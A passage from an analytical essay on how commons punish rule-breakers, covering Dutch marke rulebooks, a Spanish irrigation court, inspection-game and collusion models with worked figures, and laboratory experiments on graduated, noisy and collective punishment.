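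Rules on peat and other materials dug from the ground, which do not grow back as grass does, give this account some support. In the Dutch commons, the odds that a rule carried a penalty were about 2.4 times as high when it concerned such a resource. The English rules show no such link. De Moor and colleagues infer that people who governed themselves matched penalties to what was most at risk. But English tenants sat on the juries, so the difference in self-government is one of degree, and the comparison rests on a small number of commons from a few regions.

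The contents of the books may explain much of the gap. A markeboek also covered meetings, elections and accounts, and rules on these seldom needed a penalty. In the eight marken that De Moor and Tukker studied, rules on using the land made up 45 per cent of all rules but carried 79 per cent of the penalties. This implies that about three in four rules on use had a penalty, which is close to the English figure for all rules. An English common had no organisation of its own, so its rules may have dealt mostly with use. If so, English courts and Dutch assemblies attached penalties to rules on use about equally often. This is a conjecture, because De Moor and colleagues do not break the English rules down in this way.

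### Long lives and few penalties

De Moor and Tukker argue that the marken that lasted longest wrote the fewest penalties. Berkum, documented for 695 years, attached penalties to 32 per cent of its rules, while Exel, documented for 236 years, attached them to 57 per cent. The average for the eight marken was 44 per cent. The pattern has exceptions. Bestmen, with penalties on 56 per cent of its rules, lasted 395 years, longer than the marke of Geesteren, Mander and Vasse, which lasted 349 years with penalties on 32 per cent. De Moor and Tukker tentatively conclude that frequent meetings, where members absorbed the rules and were reminded of their duty to one another, mattered more than threats.

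The lifespans are a poor measure of how well these commons worked. Seven of the eight dissolved between 1840 and 1860, after the state had begun to tax uncultivated land and exempt newly reclaimed land. Because they ended at nearly the same time and for much the same reason, their lifespans differ mostly because their first surviving rules were written at different times. De Moor and Tukker may simply have found that older rulebooks contain fewer penalties. They acknowledge that commons that failed early left almost no records, so the eight cannot show what separates success from failure.

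Their explanation also fits poorly with their own figures. Berkum changed its rules about once every 28 years on average, and Exel about once every five. Berkum may have held many meetings that changed nothing, but the books contain no evidence that it met more often than Exel. The title *Survival without sanctioning* overstates the evidence, since even Berkum attached a penalty to nearly three-quarters of its rules on use, against about nine-tenths in Exel.

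Forsman, De Moor and colleagues (2021), in *Comparisons of historical Dutch commons inform about the long-term dynamics*, studied nine Dutch commons and found more rules with penalties in the first half of a common's life than in the second. They infer that penalties may have helped establish a common without being key to its persistence. But a written fine could remain in force for generations, so a later assembly that added few new ones may have been content with those it had.

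### What the rulebooks leave out

All these counts concern written rules, which the 2016 study calls "rules-in-form" to distinguish them from "rules-in-use". Much of what Ostrom described would not appear in a rulebook. A guard who lets a neighbour off with a warning, or accepts a drink and forgets the matter, writes nothing down. If the written fine was 5 guilders but offenders usually got a scolding the first time and paid the fine only the second, the historians would still code it as flat.

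Some entries show that practice departed from the written rule. In 1628 Exel set a fine of 20 guilders for carting peat out of the marke, 5 of which went to whoever reported the offence. By 1642 all but six inhabitants had broken the rule, and the assembly cut the fine to 4½ guilders, or 9 for anyone who had used carts from outside. Van Weeren and De Moor think the heavy fine may itself have discouraged enforcement, which agrees with Ostrom's argument for light ones. Peat may also have been worth selling despite almost any fine, and the reward may have done little to encourage informers when nearly everyone was guilty. The account books might show what offenders actually paid, but van Weeren and De Moor did not use them.

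Court records from Mula, an irrigated town in south-eastern Spain, show how farmers punished water theft in practice. Farmers there bought water at auction, and one could steal it by opening the gate beside his land. *Water Theft As Social Insurance* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2024) analyses trials before the irrigators' court from 1851 to 1948. The ordinances set a maximum fine of 25 pesetas, about a week's wage, but gave no sign of graduated penalties. The average fine was 5 pesetas, a day's wage, on top of the value of the stolen water. Farmers took turns as judges, and for the same offence they punished repeat offenders more harshly than first offenders. Their earlier version of the study, *Let the Punishment Fit the Criminal*, describes the usual first penalty as a low fine "or just a warning".

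In their model, this need not encourage theft. A farmer's need for water varies but greed is permanent, so a second theft gives the judges stronger evidence of greed than the first. A farmer who steals in an ordinary year also uses up his one lightly punished offence, which he may need in a drought. The judges fined wealthy defendants more because such defendants were unlikely to have stolen out of need.

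Mula is a single town, not one of the 24 commons, and its water rights, unusually, did not come with the land. Its records support Ostrom's claims that punishments start light and later increase. The older fine books from Castellón support only the first claim. Donna and Espín-Sánchez note that none of the repeat offenders Glick found there received a large punishment.

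## Game models of watching, error and punishment

Donna and Espín-Sánchez's model of Mula deals mainly with how heavily judges should punish a second offence. Other theorists have modelled other parts of enforcement, including how often a guard will choose to watch and what happens when honest people make mistakes. Their models are games, each made up of players, the choices open to them, and what every player earns from each combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The worked figures below are illustrative and show how changing one affects the others.

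### A farmer and a guard

In an "inspection game", a farmer who takes water out of turn gains 10 units if nobody is watching. If a guard is watching, the farmer loses the water and pays a fine, leaving him 40 units worse off than if he had waited. Each watch takes the guard 2 units of effort, and each catch earns him 20. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, analysed this game with police officers and speeding drivers.

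No fixed habit is stable in this game. If the guard always watches, the farmer never steals, so the guard gains nothing by watching and stays home. The farmer then starts to steal, and the guard goes back to watching. In the only equilibrium, the farmer steals on some days and the guard watches on some days, both unpredictably. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

If the guard watches a share *q* of the time, stealing earns the farmer 10 × (1 − *q*) − 40 × *q* on average, while waiting his turn earns 0. He always steals if the first figure is above zero and always waits if it is below. He is willing to do either only if it is exactly zero, which happens when *q* is 10/50, or 20 per cent. Similarly, if the farmer steals a share *p* of the time, a watch earns the guard 20 × *p* − 2 on average, which is zero when *p* is 2/20, or 10 per cent.

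The fine appears only in the equation that determines how often the guard watches, and the guard's reward appears only in the equation that determines how often the farmer steals. Oddly, then, changing only the fine affects how often the guard watches but not how often the farmer steals, while changing only the guard's reward affects the stealing but not the watching.

| Change | Guard watches | Farmer steals |
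|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% |
| Caught thief loses 80 instead of 40 | 11% | 10% |
| Guard earns 40 per catch instead of 20 | 20% | 5% |
| Stealing gains 5 instead of 10 | 11% | 10% |
| Watching costs 0.2 instead of 2 | 20% | 1% |

Economic theories of crime since Gary Becker's 1968 work had treated the chance of getting caught as a fixed risk, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis calls this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who found a footprint and realised that he was no longer dealing only with nature. Police respond to what people do, and they ease off when drivers slow down. In Tsebelis's account, heavier fines therefore reduce speeding only until the police notice and patrol less. Policies that make honest life more rewarding also reduce crime only temporarily, for the same reason.

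Tsebelis also cited Daniel Nagin's 1978 review of deterrence research for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. That is what the model implies, but it is a weak test. Tsebelis notes that legal systems tend to become stricter when crime rises, which could hide a real effect of penalties.

In the model, theft falls when watching takes less effort, which supports Ostrom's emphasis on rules that users can check at a glance. Such rules also make light penalties practical. If a caught thief loses 20 instead of 40, somebody has to watch a third of the time instead of a fifth, which would burden a man on patrol but not a neighbour who is there anyway.

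If a caught thief keeps the water and pays only a few pennies, stealing beats waiting even in front of a guard, and the model predicts theft every time. Castellón's fines were that small, yet recorded thefts were rare, so the full penalty there must have included more than the fine. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, hosted by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, describes one way to increase the penalty. Salmon fishermen at Teelin Bay in Ireland take turns at the best spots, and nobody has the authority to reprimand anyone who jumps the queue. The offender instead faces "pointed whispering gossip in pub and household", and violations are rare and slight. Gossip takes little effort, but somebody still has to start it, so a little second-order free riding remains.

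### Guards who can't stay at home

Tsebelis showed that his result still holds under several changes to the game, such as when the players know only their own payoffs or repeat whatever worked best last time. His critics wanted larger changes. In their published exchange, *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco argued that the players should meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook argued that there should be more than two of them.

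For a commons, a more immediate weakness is the assumption that the guard's reward does not depend on the fine. In Castellón, accusers received a share of the fine. If a guard keeps half of a fine of 40, doubling the fine also doubles his reward, from 20 to 40. Watching falls to 11 per cent, but theft also falls, from 10 to 5 per cent, because the guard has more to gain from catching a thief. Franz Weissing had worked with Ostrom on game models of shared resources while she was writing her book. In *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that Tsebelis's result "holds in some cases but not in others", depending on the links between the player whose payoffs change and the other players.

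The model also lets the guard choose whether to watch. If he had to watch a quarter of the time regardless, stealing would earn the farmer 7.5 − 10, a loss, so he would never steal. A village can remove the guard's choice by making the watch a compulsory turn and fining anyone who misses it, as several Dutch *marken* did. Tsebelis argues that police who fixed their patrols in advance would cut back as soon as offences stopped, but this applies only to police who are free to cut back. When the watch is compulsory, the fine for theft has a different effect, because doubling it reduces the watching the village needs from just over 20 per cent of the time to just over 11.

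Somebody must check that the guards do their rounds, which is often easier than checking every user. In some community forests in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, each guard has his own section. FAO, drawing on fieldwork by Arun Agrawal, reports that freshly cut grass or branches in a section are a sign of a lazy guard, and that the village council may cut his pay or dismiss him. In Kottapalle, a village in southern India, field guards earn less than a labourer's daily wage but keep all of the small fines. Like the Japanese detectives, they earn more when more people break the rules. The Uttar Pradesh guards have a reason to want no offences at all, so they are closer to the guard who cannot go home.

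Neither arrangement removes rule-breaking. Agrawal found that villagers cut and grazed illegally even where the council spent heavily on guards. FAO regards this as a good match for the mixed equilibrium, in which users sometimes cheat and guards sometimes watch. The guards' frequent absence is consistent with that equilibrium, but the forests were also scattered, and in some places caste prejudice biased the guards' reports, so the same facts have explanations outside the game.

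Heavy fines also make bribery more tempting. The guard in the first example earns 20 from a catch, while the thief loses 40, so any bribe between 20 and 40 leaves both better off. If the fine doubles and the reward doesn't, the range widens to 20 to 80. According to the FAO, the main abuse among Japan's village detectives was overlooking repeated offences in return for sexual favours. The villages sent detectives out in teams and held each team jointly responsible, so an offender had to win over more than one man.

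Paying guards avoids relying on volunteers. Breen and Tavoni's *Guards vs Vigilantes* compares communities where users punish one another with communities that tax themselves to hire guards, in a model where the most profitable behaviour gradually spreads. Hired guards can keep everyone within the limit under a wider range of conditions than mutual punishment can. They can also lock in an outcome in which every user takes too much and pays a penalty too small to deter him. Glick's reading of the Castellón fines as a price is close to this, although the thefts there were far from universal.

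Field data on guards offer some support for this but are inconclusive. FAO cites a Philippine study in which 80 per cent of small irrigation systems operated without formal guards, against 30 per cent of those above 100 hectares. It also cites a survey by Shui Yan Tang in which users routinely kept the rules in 13 of 14 farmer-owned systems with guards but in only 5 of 11 without. Tang did not control for the size of the systems, and villages that can organise a guard may also be better organised in other ways.

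### Mistakes and retaliation

Trigger strategies need no guards. Suppose 20 farmers adopt the permanent version, in which one breach ends cooperation for good. Each of them slips in 5 per cent of seasons, because a child leaves the gate open or a cow gets through a fence. The chance that a season passes without any breach is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent. The first breach therefore comes within 1.6 seasons on average, and fewer than one such group in a hundred would get through five seasons. If each farmer slipped in only 1 per cent of seasons, the average time to the first breach would be five and a half seasons.

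Trigger strategies look attractive in theory because nobody has to carry out the threat, so its severity does no harm. FAO objects that this leaves out mistakes, which farmers who face bad weather and poverty will often make. It also sees no good reason for nineteen compliant farmers to ruin their own canal to punish the twentieth. The threat may also not be credible, because the offender can propose that everyone forget the breach, and the others may well agree since all of them would gain by resuming cooperation. An offender who expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

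One remedy is to retaliate for a limited time. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members see only the market price, not one another's output. The price falls both when a member overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a set level, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again.

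Farmers who can see only the water level at the tail of the canal are in the same position, because both drought and theft lower it. In this example, restraint earns each farmer 10 a season and a general scramble for water earns nothing. When everyone is honest, the tail runs low in 20 per cent of seasons. If one farmer secretly takes more, he earns an extra 5 and the tail runs low in 50 per cent of seasons. For simplicity, the farmers value future seasons as highly as the present one.

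If low water sets off two seasons of scrambling, the farmers average five good seasons followed by two bad ones, and each earns about 7.1 a season. A scramble therefore costs each farmer 14.3. Cheating makes a scramble 30 percentage points more likely, so it costs the cheat 4.3 on average, less than the 5 he gains. Three seasons of scrambling are enough to deter cheating. Average earnings fall to 6.25 a season, but a scramble then costs each farmer 18.75, so cheating costs the cheat 5.6 on average, more than he gains.

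Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so the farmers know that every scramble follows a drought. They have to scramble anyway, because if they ignored low water, anyone could steal without being punished. Honest farmers lose more than a third of their income to these false alarms. Real people may do even worse, since permanent price wars described players' behaviour better than temporary ones in the laboratory markets of *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*.

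Making the retaliation milder still can backfire. Suppose the tail dries out completely in 2 per cent of honest seasons and in 12 per cent of seasons with a thief. The farmers could overlook ordinary low water and scramble only when the tail is dry, for six seasons at a time. This also deters theft, and average earnings rise from 6.25 to 8.9. In a 1992 passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce explained that lighter punishment for a wider range of results is usually less efficient because of its "poorer ability to discriminate between good and bad behavior".

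This is a serious theoretical argument against light penalties, but it depends on two features of the cartel. The members can punish only by giving up cooperation, which hurts everyone, and they cannot tell from the price whom to blame. A village that knows who opened the gate can fine him alone while the other nineteen go on irrigating, and the fine transfers money instead of destroying a harvest. FAO adds that a village has options besides cooperating and defecting, such as holding an enquiry or giving a warning. Pearce's principle that heavy punishment should wait for strong evidence still applies to such a village, where evidence against a particular person can accumulate.

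### What a breach reveals

Suppose that 5 per cent of users are opportunists who break the rules in half of all seasons, and that the rest break them by mistake in 5 per cent of seasons. At first, the odds that a given user is an opportunist are 1 to 19. An opportunist is ten times as likely as another user to break the rules in any season, so each breach multiplies the odds by ten. After one breach they are 10 to 19, which is a probability of 34 per cent. After breaches in two successive seasons they are 100 to 19, or 84 per cent, and after three they are 1,000 to 19, or 98 per cent.

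Most first offenders are therefore ordinary users, as Ostrom believed, even though each opportunist breaks the rules far more often. In a group of 20 with one opportunist, expelling people at their first breach would remove almost one ordinary user every season. By the third successive breach, the offender is almost certainly an opportunist rather than an unlucky ordinary user.

Clean seasons are evidence too. An opportunist has a clean season half the time and an ordinary user 95 per cent of the time, so each clean season nearly halves the odds that a user is an opportunist, and about four cancel one breach. Three breaches in a row leave a 98 per cent chance that the user is an opportunist, but three breaches spread over ten seasons leave only a 37 per cent chance. A village that counts offences over a whole lifetime will end up treating many careless people as opportunists, which is a reason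 to let old offences lapse.

False accusations also weaken the evidence. If guards also accuse 5 per cent of the people who kept the rules that season, one accusation raises the probability that the accused is an opportunist to only 22 per cent, and three raise it to 89 per cent. The penalty should then rise more slowly.

Graduated punishment would not work if everyone broke rules by mistake at the same rate. A second breach would then be only bad luck, and a village would have no reason to impose a heavier penalty. Iwasa and Lee (2013), in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, also make graduated punishment depend on differences between people. The Mula model meets this condition because its farmers differ in greed.

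Villages also consider evidence beyond the number of offences. In the Japanese villages, if an offender's apology was unsatisfactory, the head of his household or his temple priest had to apologise for him and offer a larger fine. Ostracism came later, also in stages. The village first cut off social contact, and cut off economic dealings only if the offender showed no remorse and did not change. Apologising takes little effort, so an apology is evidence of character only if an unrepentant person finds it hard to make convincingly, which is more plausible among neighbours than among strangers. The forest councils of Uttar Pradesh often excused even repeat offenders who apologised in public or in writing. Agrawal argues that they did this because the apology strengthened the council's authority over everyone else. That purpose differs from distinguishing opportunists from the unlucky, and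 could conflict with it.

### Violations that stay hidden

A village has to see breaches to learn from them, and it can deter users only if they expect to be seen. A user who cares only about his own payoff keeps the rule if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. The penalty is everything he loses by being caught, including water he has to give back. In the inspection game the penalty was 50 and the gain was 10, so the turning point was a 20 per cent chance of detection. For the same gain, the penalty has to exceed 200 if guards catch one theft in 20, and 1,000 if they catch one in 100.

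The condition also shows why penalties should rise with the seriousness of an offence. Suppose an extra hour of water is worth 10, a whole night is worth 40, and guards catch a quarter of all thefts. With a flat penalty of 100, a thief loses 25 on average, which deters him from stealing an hour but not a night. A flat penalty of 200 deters both, but a man caught overrunning by an hour because he fell asleep also pays 200. Penalties of 50 for an hour and 200 for a night still deter both thefts, and the man who fell asleep pays only 50.

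False alarms make the condition harder to meet. If guards sometimes punish compliant users too, only the extra risk of punishment from cheating deters anyone, and that extra risk is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The table shows the effect when a cheater gains 10 and guards wrongly punish 2 per cent of compliant users each season.

| Chance that a cheat is caught | Penalty needed | Average cost per season to a user who always complies |
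|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 56 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 333 | 6.7 |
| 3% | 1,000 | 20 |

If guards catch only 2 per cent of cheats, no penalty deters cheating, because honest users are just as likely to be punished. Poorer detection calls for a higher penalty, which makes each false alarm more harmful. By contrast, a farmer who leaves his gate open by accident is as hard to catch as a thief, so the average amount he pays for such slips barely changes as detection falls and the penalty rises. But if a guard does catch him, he may lose his livelihood.

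The fines a group can collect without an outside enforcer are also limited. FAO, drawing on work by Marcel Fafchamps, points out that an offender will pay a fine only if staying in the group is still worth more to him than leaving. If membership is worth 20 a season more than his best alternative, and he values each future season at 90 per cent of the one before, his future membership is worth 18 + 16.2 + 14.6 and so on, which adds up to 180. He will leave rather than pay a larger fine, so the group could not collect the penalty of 333 in the table.

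Some groups can raise the ceiling by making it worse to leave. In Marovo, in the Solomon Islands, people hold the fishing and land rights they depend on through many branches of their families. Several kin groups may act together to cut off a notorious poacher, leaving him almost nowhere to go. Most groups would find it easier to improve detection, as the forest users did when they banned cutting at night.

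High penalties bring another danger when a victim or accuser collects some of the money. FAO warns that people may take revenge by making false accusations and claiming the payment, and that envy and rivalry develop easily in small communities, where everyone knows everyone. It concludes that even a village may need a central authority that its members consider fair. A court like Valencia's makes this kind of revenge harder because it hears the accused in public.

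Detection also depends on how many other people are cheating. In *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*, Tabarrok (1997) notes that police and courts have limited capacity, so each offender's chance of punishment falls as offences multiply. For example, if each of 100 farmers can gain 10 by stealing, the penalty is 40, and guards can catch five thieves a season, stealing is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below a quarter. If fewer than 20 farmers steal, the risk is too high and they stop, but if more than 20 do, stealing becomes worthwhile for everyone.

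The same village, with the same guards and the same fines, can therefore settle into either near-total compliance or near-total theft. The farmers are purely selfish, yet each one's decision depends on what he expects the others to do. Like Levi's taxpayers, they watch one another, but they do so only to judge how busy the guards are. The model suggests that a village with widespread theft may do better to concentrate its guards on a few fields and stop theft in them one at a time than to spread the guards thinly.

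### When a light first penalty works

A small first penalty can deter theft because getting caught also ends the thief's clean record. Suppose a theft gains 10 units, guards find half of all breaches, and the penalty is 2 for a first offence and 120 for each later one. The first penalty alone takes only 1 unit from a thief on average. Suppose also that even a careful user breaks a rule by accident in 5 per cent of seasons. A user with a record then expects to lose 3 units a season to penalties for accidents, while a user with a clean record would lose only 2 the first time an accident is caught. If users value each future season at 90 per cent of the one before, the clean record is worth about 22 units. A thief who is caught therefore loses about 24 in all. With an even chance of being caught, the average loss is 12, which is more than the gain from the theft. The Mula model relies on the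 same effect.

A clean record is valuable only to someone who expects to be around to use it. A farmer who plans to sell his land after the harvest faces an average penalty of 1 and a gain of 10, so he steals. Someone who values next season half as much as this one will steal too. Leniency therefore works only among people who deal with each other repeatedly and care about the future, as in Ostrom's long-lasting cases. FAO notes that ostracism loses much of its force where people can easily move away. The heavy penalties at the top of the scale therefore weaken there, along with the value of a clean record.

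Leniency also requires that the group can recover from the breaches it tolerates while it learns who the opportunists are. Suppose that a village loses 100 units whenever it expels a reliable member, and that an opportunist commits about 0.45 more breaches a season than an ordinary user. After one breach, the chance that the offender is an opportunist is 34 per cent, and expelling him makes sense only if another breach would do more than about 420 units of damage. This threshold drops to 42 after two successive breaches and to about 4 after three. The comparison is crude because it looks only one season ahead, but it gives a reason for escalating sanctions. Yamanaka could therefore safely wait, but Shiwa could not, because its dikes were at risk.

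The group must also be able to trace a breach to the person who committed it. If farmers can see only that the tail of the canal is dry, they cannot keep individual records and can punish only collectively, as the cartel does. When guards miss many breaches, a clean record is weak evidence that a user is trustworthy. If guards see every breach, ten clean seasons reduce the probability that a user is an opportunist from 5 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. If they see one breach in ten, it falls only to about 3 per cent. A clean record is also worth much less to the user, because someone with a bad record is seldom caught again. With detection at 10 per cent and the same penalties of 2 and 120, a thief loses less than 1 unit on average from a first theft, so a light first fine is in effect a low price for water.

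## Controlled experiments on mild, strict and mistaken punishment

Villages choose their own penalties, so a village may have light fines because its people already keep the rules. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by putting strangers into groups and deciding which penalty each group gets.

Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, tested Ostrom's fifth principle, graduated sanctions, in a laboratory game. Participants drew on a shared resource and could sanction one another. Some groups used graduated sanctions, whose severity depended on how much the offender had broken the rules before, and others used strict ones. The experimenters imposed the type of sanction on some groups and let others choose it. Graduated sanctions worked better than strict ones in the long term, but the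 results only partly supported an advantage from letting groups choose.

When the experimenters imposed the sanction, its leniency cannot have resulted from the players' good behaviour. The result fits both Ostrom's view that a harsh penalty turns occasional offenders against the rules and the game models in which a clean record is worth protecting. However, the long term in a laboratory lasts rounds rather than decades, and comparing two kinds of sanction does not show how well the groups would have done with none.

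### Punishing on doubtful evidence

Most experiments on punishment add a second stage to the contribution game that Ostrom described. After seeing what the others contributed, each player may pay to reduce someone else's earnings, typically losing 1 unit for every 3 that the target loses. A selfish player would leave punishing to others, but many players pay even when doing so cannot build their reputation. Second-order free riding is therefore less of an obstacle in the laboratory than the theory implies, at least when punishing is cheap. When players have accurate information, their willingness to punish usually keeps contributions high.

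Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, varied how accurately players saw one another's contributions. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each player received 20 units a round and chose how many to put into a common account, which paid 0.4 units to every member for each unit put in. Each player earned 32 units if all four gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything. Players also had 10 units each a round to spend on punishment, at the usual rate of 3 units taken from the punished player for each unit spent. Depending on the group, the contributions players saw were correct always, 90 per cent of the time or half of the time. A wrong signal was a random number between 0 and 20. Twelve groups played at each level of accuracy.

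At 90 per cent accuracy, a player who gives everything runs a 27 per cent risk each round that at least one of the other three will see a lower figure. At 50 per cent accuracy, the risk is 88 per cent. Players punished more often when information was inaccurate, although each punishment was milder. The legal maxim that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent suffer suggests they would have held back. Free riders were punished lightly and changed their behaviour only a little, while many cooperators were punished unfairly. Groups with slightly inaccurate information ended up about as well off as groups that could not punish at all. Groups with very inaccurate information were worse off, although players could have avoided this by not punishing. People do not seem naturally inclined to follow Pearce's advice to save heavy punishment for strong evidence.

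Ten rounds may be too few to judge whether punishment benefits a group. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) found that, when players have accurate information, punishment costs a group more than it gains for roughly the first ten rounds of a 50-round game. After that, cooperation stays high with little punishment, and the gains exceed the costs. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, therefore ran 50 rounds of a version with sometimes inaccurate information, with 339 students in fixed groups of three.

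Each student received 20 tokens a round and could contribute either all of them or none. A contribution gave 10 points to each of the three members, so it lowered the contributor's own earnings by 10 points and raised the group's total by 10. In half of the groups, a contribution had a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution. Failures to contribute were always recorded correctly, so the only errors were false alarms. A group whose members always contributed could expect about 15 of these over the game.

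Some groups could not punish. In the others, a player could spend up to 5 points a round punishing each of the other members. With "regular" punishment, each point spent took 3 points from the target, but the target could not lose more than he had earned in that round. With "strong" punishment, each point spent took 6 points, without that limit.

| Records | Punishment available | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishment points received per round | Net earnings per round |
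|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.59 | – | 22.80 |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 |
| 10% false alarms | None | 4.04 | – | 22.02 |
| 10% false alarms | Regular | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 |
| 10% false alarms | Strong | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 |

When records were accurate, players earned more under harsher punishment. When records included false alarms, they earned the least under regular punishment. It raised contributions enough to add about 2.8 points a round to each player's income, but the punishment itself took away about 5.7. Strong punishment added 6 points and took away about 4.5, which left players slightly better off than without punishment, though the difference was too small to be meaningful. Earnings had settled by the second half of the game, so a longer game would probably have ended the same way.

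The loss from regular punishment is less certain than it appears in the table. When Ambrus and Greiner compared group averages, they found no significant difference between regular punishment and none in the noisy condition (p = 0.319). The loss is significant only in their regression, which pools all the rounds and treatments. The difference between regular and strong punishment is better supported (p = 0.033).

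Their figures also suggest why regular punishment did so badly. A player who withheld his tokens gained 10 points. In the noisy condition, a record of no contribution lost him at most about 6.7 points on average under regular punishment, and about 10 under strong punishment. So regular punishment was frequent and used up many points, but withholding was still profitable. This suggests that light fines may work poorly, at least where honest people often look guilty.

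Punishing contributors also made them less likely to contribute in the next round, and the effect grew with the amount of punishment. Contributors whose records wrongly showed that they had not contributed reacted less badly than those punished despite a correct record, presumably because an honest mistake is easier to forgive than spite, but both groups cooperated less afterwards.

Neither experiment tests graduated sanctions, because the software shuffled the players' labels every round so that nobody could tell who had done what before. The shuffling was meant to keep reputation out of the results, but it also made it impossible to treat a first offence differently from a fifth. Players had to decide on the evidence of a single round, and in a group of cooperators nearly all the accusations in any one round are false. Villagers who know one another can wait for a second accusation. With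 a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, an honest contributor is accused twice in a row in only one of every hundred pairs of rounds.

### Who should decide

Deciding on punishment together might also filter out mistakes and spite. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) compared groups where any member could punish, groups where only one member could, and groups that decided by majority vote whether to punish a given member. Majority voting produced more cooperation and higher average earnings, whether members had accurate or inaccurate information. It seems to have worked mainly by reducing punishment of people who had contributed.

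A study by Nynke van Miltenburg and colleagues (2014) found nearly the opposite. Contributions were highest when individuals could punish on their own, lower under majority rule and lowest when the group had to be unanimous, because groups often failed to agree on any punishment. A vote blocks some bad punishments and some good ones, so its value depends on which kind would be more common without it. Where individuals rarely punish cooperators, a voting rule has few bad punishments to prevent.

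Giving one authority the power to punish has a similarly mixed record. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016) compares central with mutual punishment at several levels of accuracy. With perfect or extremely poor information, groups did about equally well under either. At intermediate levels, mutual punishment escalated and was very wasteful, although it kept cooperation going for longer. Mutual punishment, unlike central punishment, often fell on cooperators. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players could choose between institutions, and the popularity of the central authority depended on how well they could see each other's conduct and on whether cooperators were safe from punishment.

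Another way to limit the harm is to reward cooperators instead of punishing free riders. In *Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pan, Li and colleagues compared rewards from a central authority, rewards from other players and no rewards in games where players could not fully observe contributions. Central rewards generally produced the most cooperation and participants liked them best, while rewards from other players produced the greatest economic efficiency.

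A mistaken reward is easier to tolerate than a mistaken fine, because no honest person loses income he was counting on. But rewards are expensive when most people cooperate. By Ostrom's figures, Castellón would have owed about 24,800 rewards a year, whereas it levied about 200 fines for theft. Rewards suit a group in which cooperation is rare, and fines become cheaper as cooperation spreads.

### Patience with a first offence

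*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, so each player always knew whose move they were seeing. In each round, a player could pay a cost to give the partner a benefit 1.5 to 4 times as large, depending on the treatment. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight, and the partner saw only the result. After each round the game continued with a probability of seven in eight, so it lasted eight rounds on average.

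A permanent trigger strategy works poorly here. Two players who both mean to cooperate get through a round without an error 77 per cent of the time, so the first accidental defection comes after about four rounds on average. Waiting for two defections in a row before punishing is much safer, because a partner who means to cooperate will defect by accident in both of two given rounds only once in 64 times.

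Players seemed to understand this. Wherever the benefit was large enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, successful strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate for the first defection. Many were also forgiving, with players trying to return to cooperation after a punishment. This leniency is close to the first step of graduated sanctions, but the players could punish only by withdrawing cooperation. A patient player also had to absorb the loss alone, whereas a village guard who lets a neighbour off with a warning shares it with everybody on the canal.

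Leniency of this kind assumes that offences are detected. In a contribution game run by Sousa (2010), punishment took effect only some of the time, and it could not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a game in which one player can take from another and an outsider decides, on uncertain evidence, whether to punish. Potential takers responded strongly to the probability of punishment they expected, but not to the size of the sanction. The outsiders responded to the quality of the evidence and ignored both the sanction and the harm.

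This supports Ostrom's belief that getting caught matters more than the size of the fine. But it is hard to reconcile fully with Ambrus and Greiner's finding that doubling the force of punishment raised contributions from 9.6 to 16 in the noisy condition. Their players, however, had 50 rounds to learn from experience what the penalty cost them. People who have only read the size of a fine in the instructions may pay less attention to it.

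### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence against small fines comes from a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by a fixed time, and when they came late a teacher had to wait. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose over the following weeks until it was about twice as common as before. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed at its new level. Lateness did not change in this way at the four centres without a fine.

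Economists would normally expect a fine to reduce the behaviour it punishes, even if only slightly. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence of being late was 10 shekels. Before, those who were often late did not know what the centre might eventually do, and might have worried that it would refuse to keep their child. The second is that parents had regarded the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Psychologists and economists call this loss of goodwill "crowding out".

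The two explanations have different implications for a rising penalty. If parents became bolder because they had learned the worst that could happen, a visibly escalating fine should not have that effect, because they would expect the next fine to be higher. A parent who came late once a week for the twelve weeks of the fine paid 120 shekels in total. If each fine had been 10 shekels higher than the last, the same parent would have paid 780 shekels and would have noticed the increase long before the twelfth week.

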